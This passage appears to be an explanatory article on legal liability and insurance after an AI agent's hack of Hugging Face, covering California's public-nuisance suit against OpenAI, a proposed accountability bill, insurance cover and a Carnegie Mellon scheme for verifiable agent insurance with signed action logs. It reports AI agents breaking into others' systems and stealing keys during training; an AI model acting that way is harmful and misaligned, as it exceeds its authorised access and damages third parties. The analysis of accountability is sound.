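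The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says a group of states regards the incident as a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of testing dangerous technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents".

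California's main legal theory avoids some of the problems of a negligence claim. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Bonta calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. The state can therefore sue without having suffered losses of its own. It also alleges that OpenAI misled people about safety. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the allegedly risky practices. Boone mentions no compensation for Hugging Face.

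Foreseeability will probably be central. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July. That reply may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also suggests that the industry recognises the risk.

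Congress could make civil liability clearer. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, would make the companies behind AI agents liable when those agents hack into other people's systems (Lopez, 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*). How the bill would apply to customised training would depend largely on whether the company "behind" an agent is the renter, the base-model developer or both. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers that he opposes a liability exemption for AI labs, according to Tucker.

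### What insurance may cover

A small renter may not have $500,000, and without insurance the victim's claim and the provider's indemnity would then be worth little. Three common types of business insurance could cover the loss, but their wording varies, and insurers wrote much of it with human attackers in mind.

Cyber insurance usually pays for investigating and repairing the policyholder's own systems after a security failure, and often for claims by others. An insurer might argue that no security failure occurred, because the renter had authorised its agent to use the training server. Some policies also cover malicious code that spreads from the policyholder's computers, which fits an attack on an outsider better. Cover for unexpected cloud bills, if included, may require unauthorised use by a third party. It would help the agency whose keys were stolen, but probably not the operator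 of the DN42 agent.

Technology errors and omissions insurance covers mistakes in products or services that a company supplies to customers. It could cover a renter whose finished agent damages a client's database. It is less likely to cover the renter if an agent attacks a stranger during training, before the renter has supplied anything. Many policies exclude liability that a company accepts only by contract, so a renter should ask whether its promise to indemnify the compute provider is covered.

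General liability insurance mainly covers injury and physical damage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to their policies. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, probably including agents built on language models. A renter should check for these exclusions at renewal and ask for written confirmation that its cyber policy covers acts by its own agents.

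Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have proposed a more automatic form of protection. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, argue that current remedies are slow, may bear little relation to the user's loss and often depend on logs held by the company facing the claim. They note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms also cap liability at twelve months' fees, with exceptions. Their system works as follows:

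1. The company that runs an agent makes a specific promise, such as never emailing anyone outside an approved list. It locks money in an account that a program on a blockchain controls.
2. Software records the agent's actions and sends the user signed fingerprints of the record, so that later changes are detectable.
3. A user who suspects a broken promise files a claim and pays a deposit, which discourages unfounded claims.
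4. An independent verifier checks the record. If the agent broke the promise, or the company fails to produce a matching record within three days, the program pays the user a fixed sum.

In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. That rose to 79.8%, with a false-positive rate of 7.4%, when the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and important actions in a structured form. If 50 out of 1,000 runs contained a violation, the system would correctly flag about 40 and wrongly flag about 70, so paying every flagged claim automatically would be expensive.

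The proposal works more like a security deposit than ordinary insurance, because each company sets aside its own money instead of sharing the risk with others. Only a registered participant in the agent's session can claim, so a hospital that an agent attacked from a rented server would get nothing, although the preserved record could help it prove negligence. A renter could offer outsiders similar protection by buying a policy that pays them directly, but an insurer would first need enough data on agent incidents to set a price.
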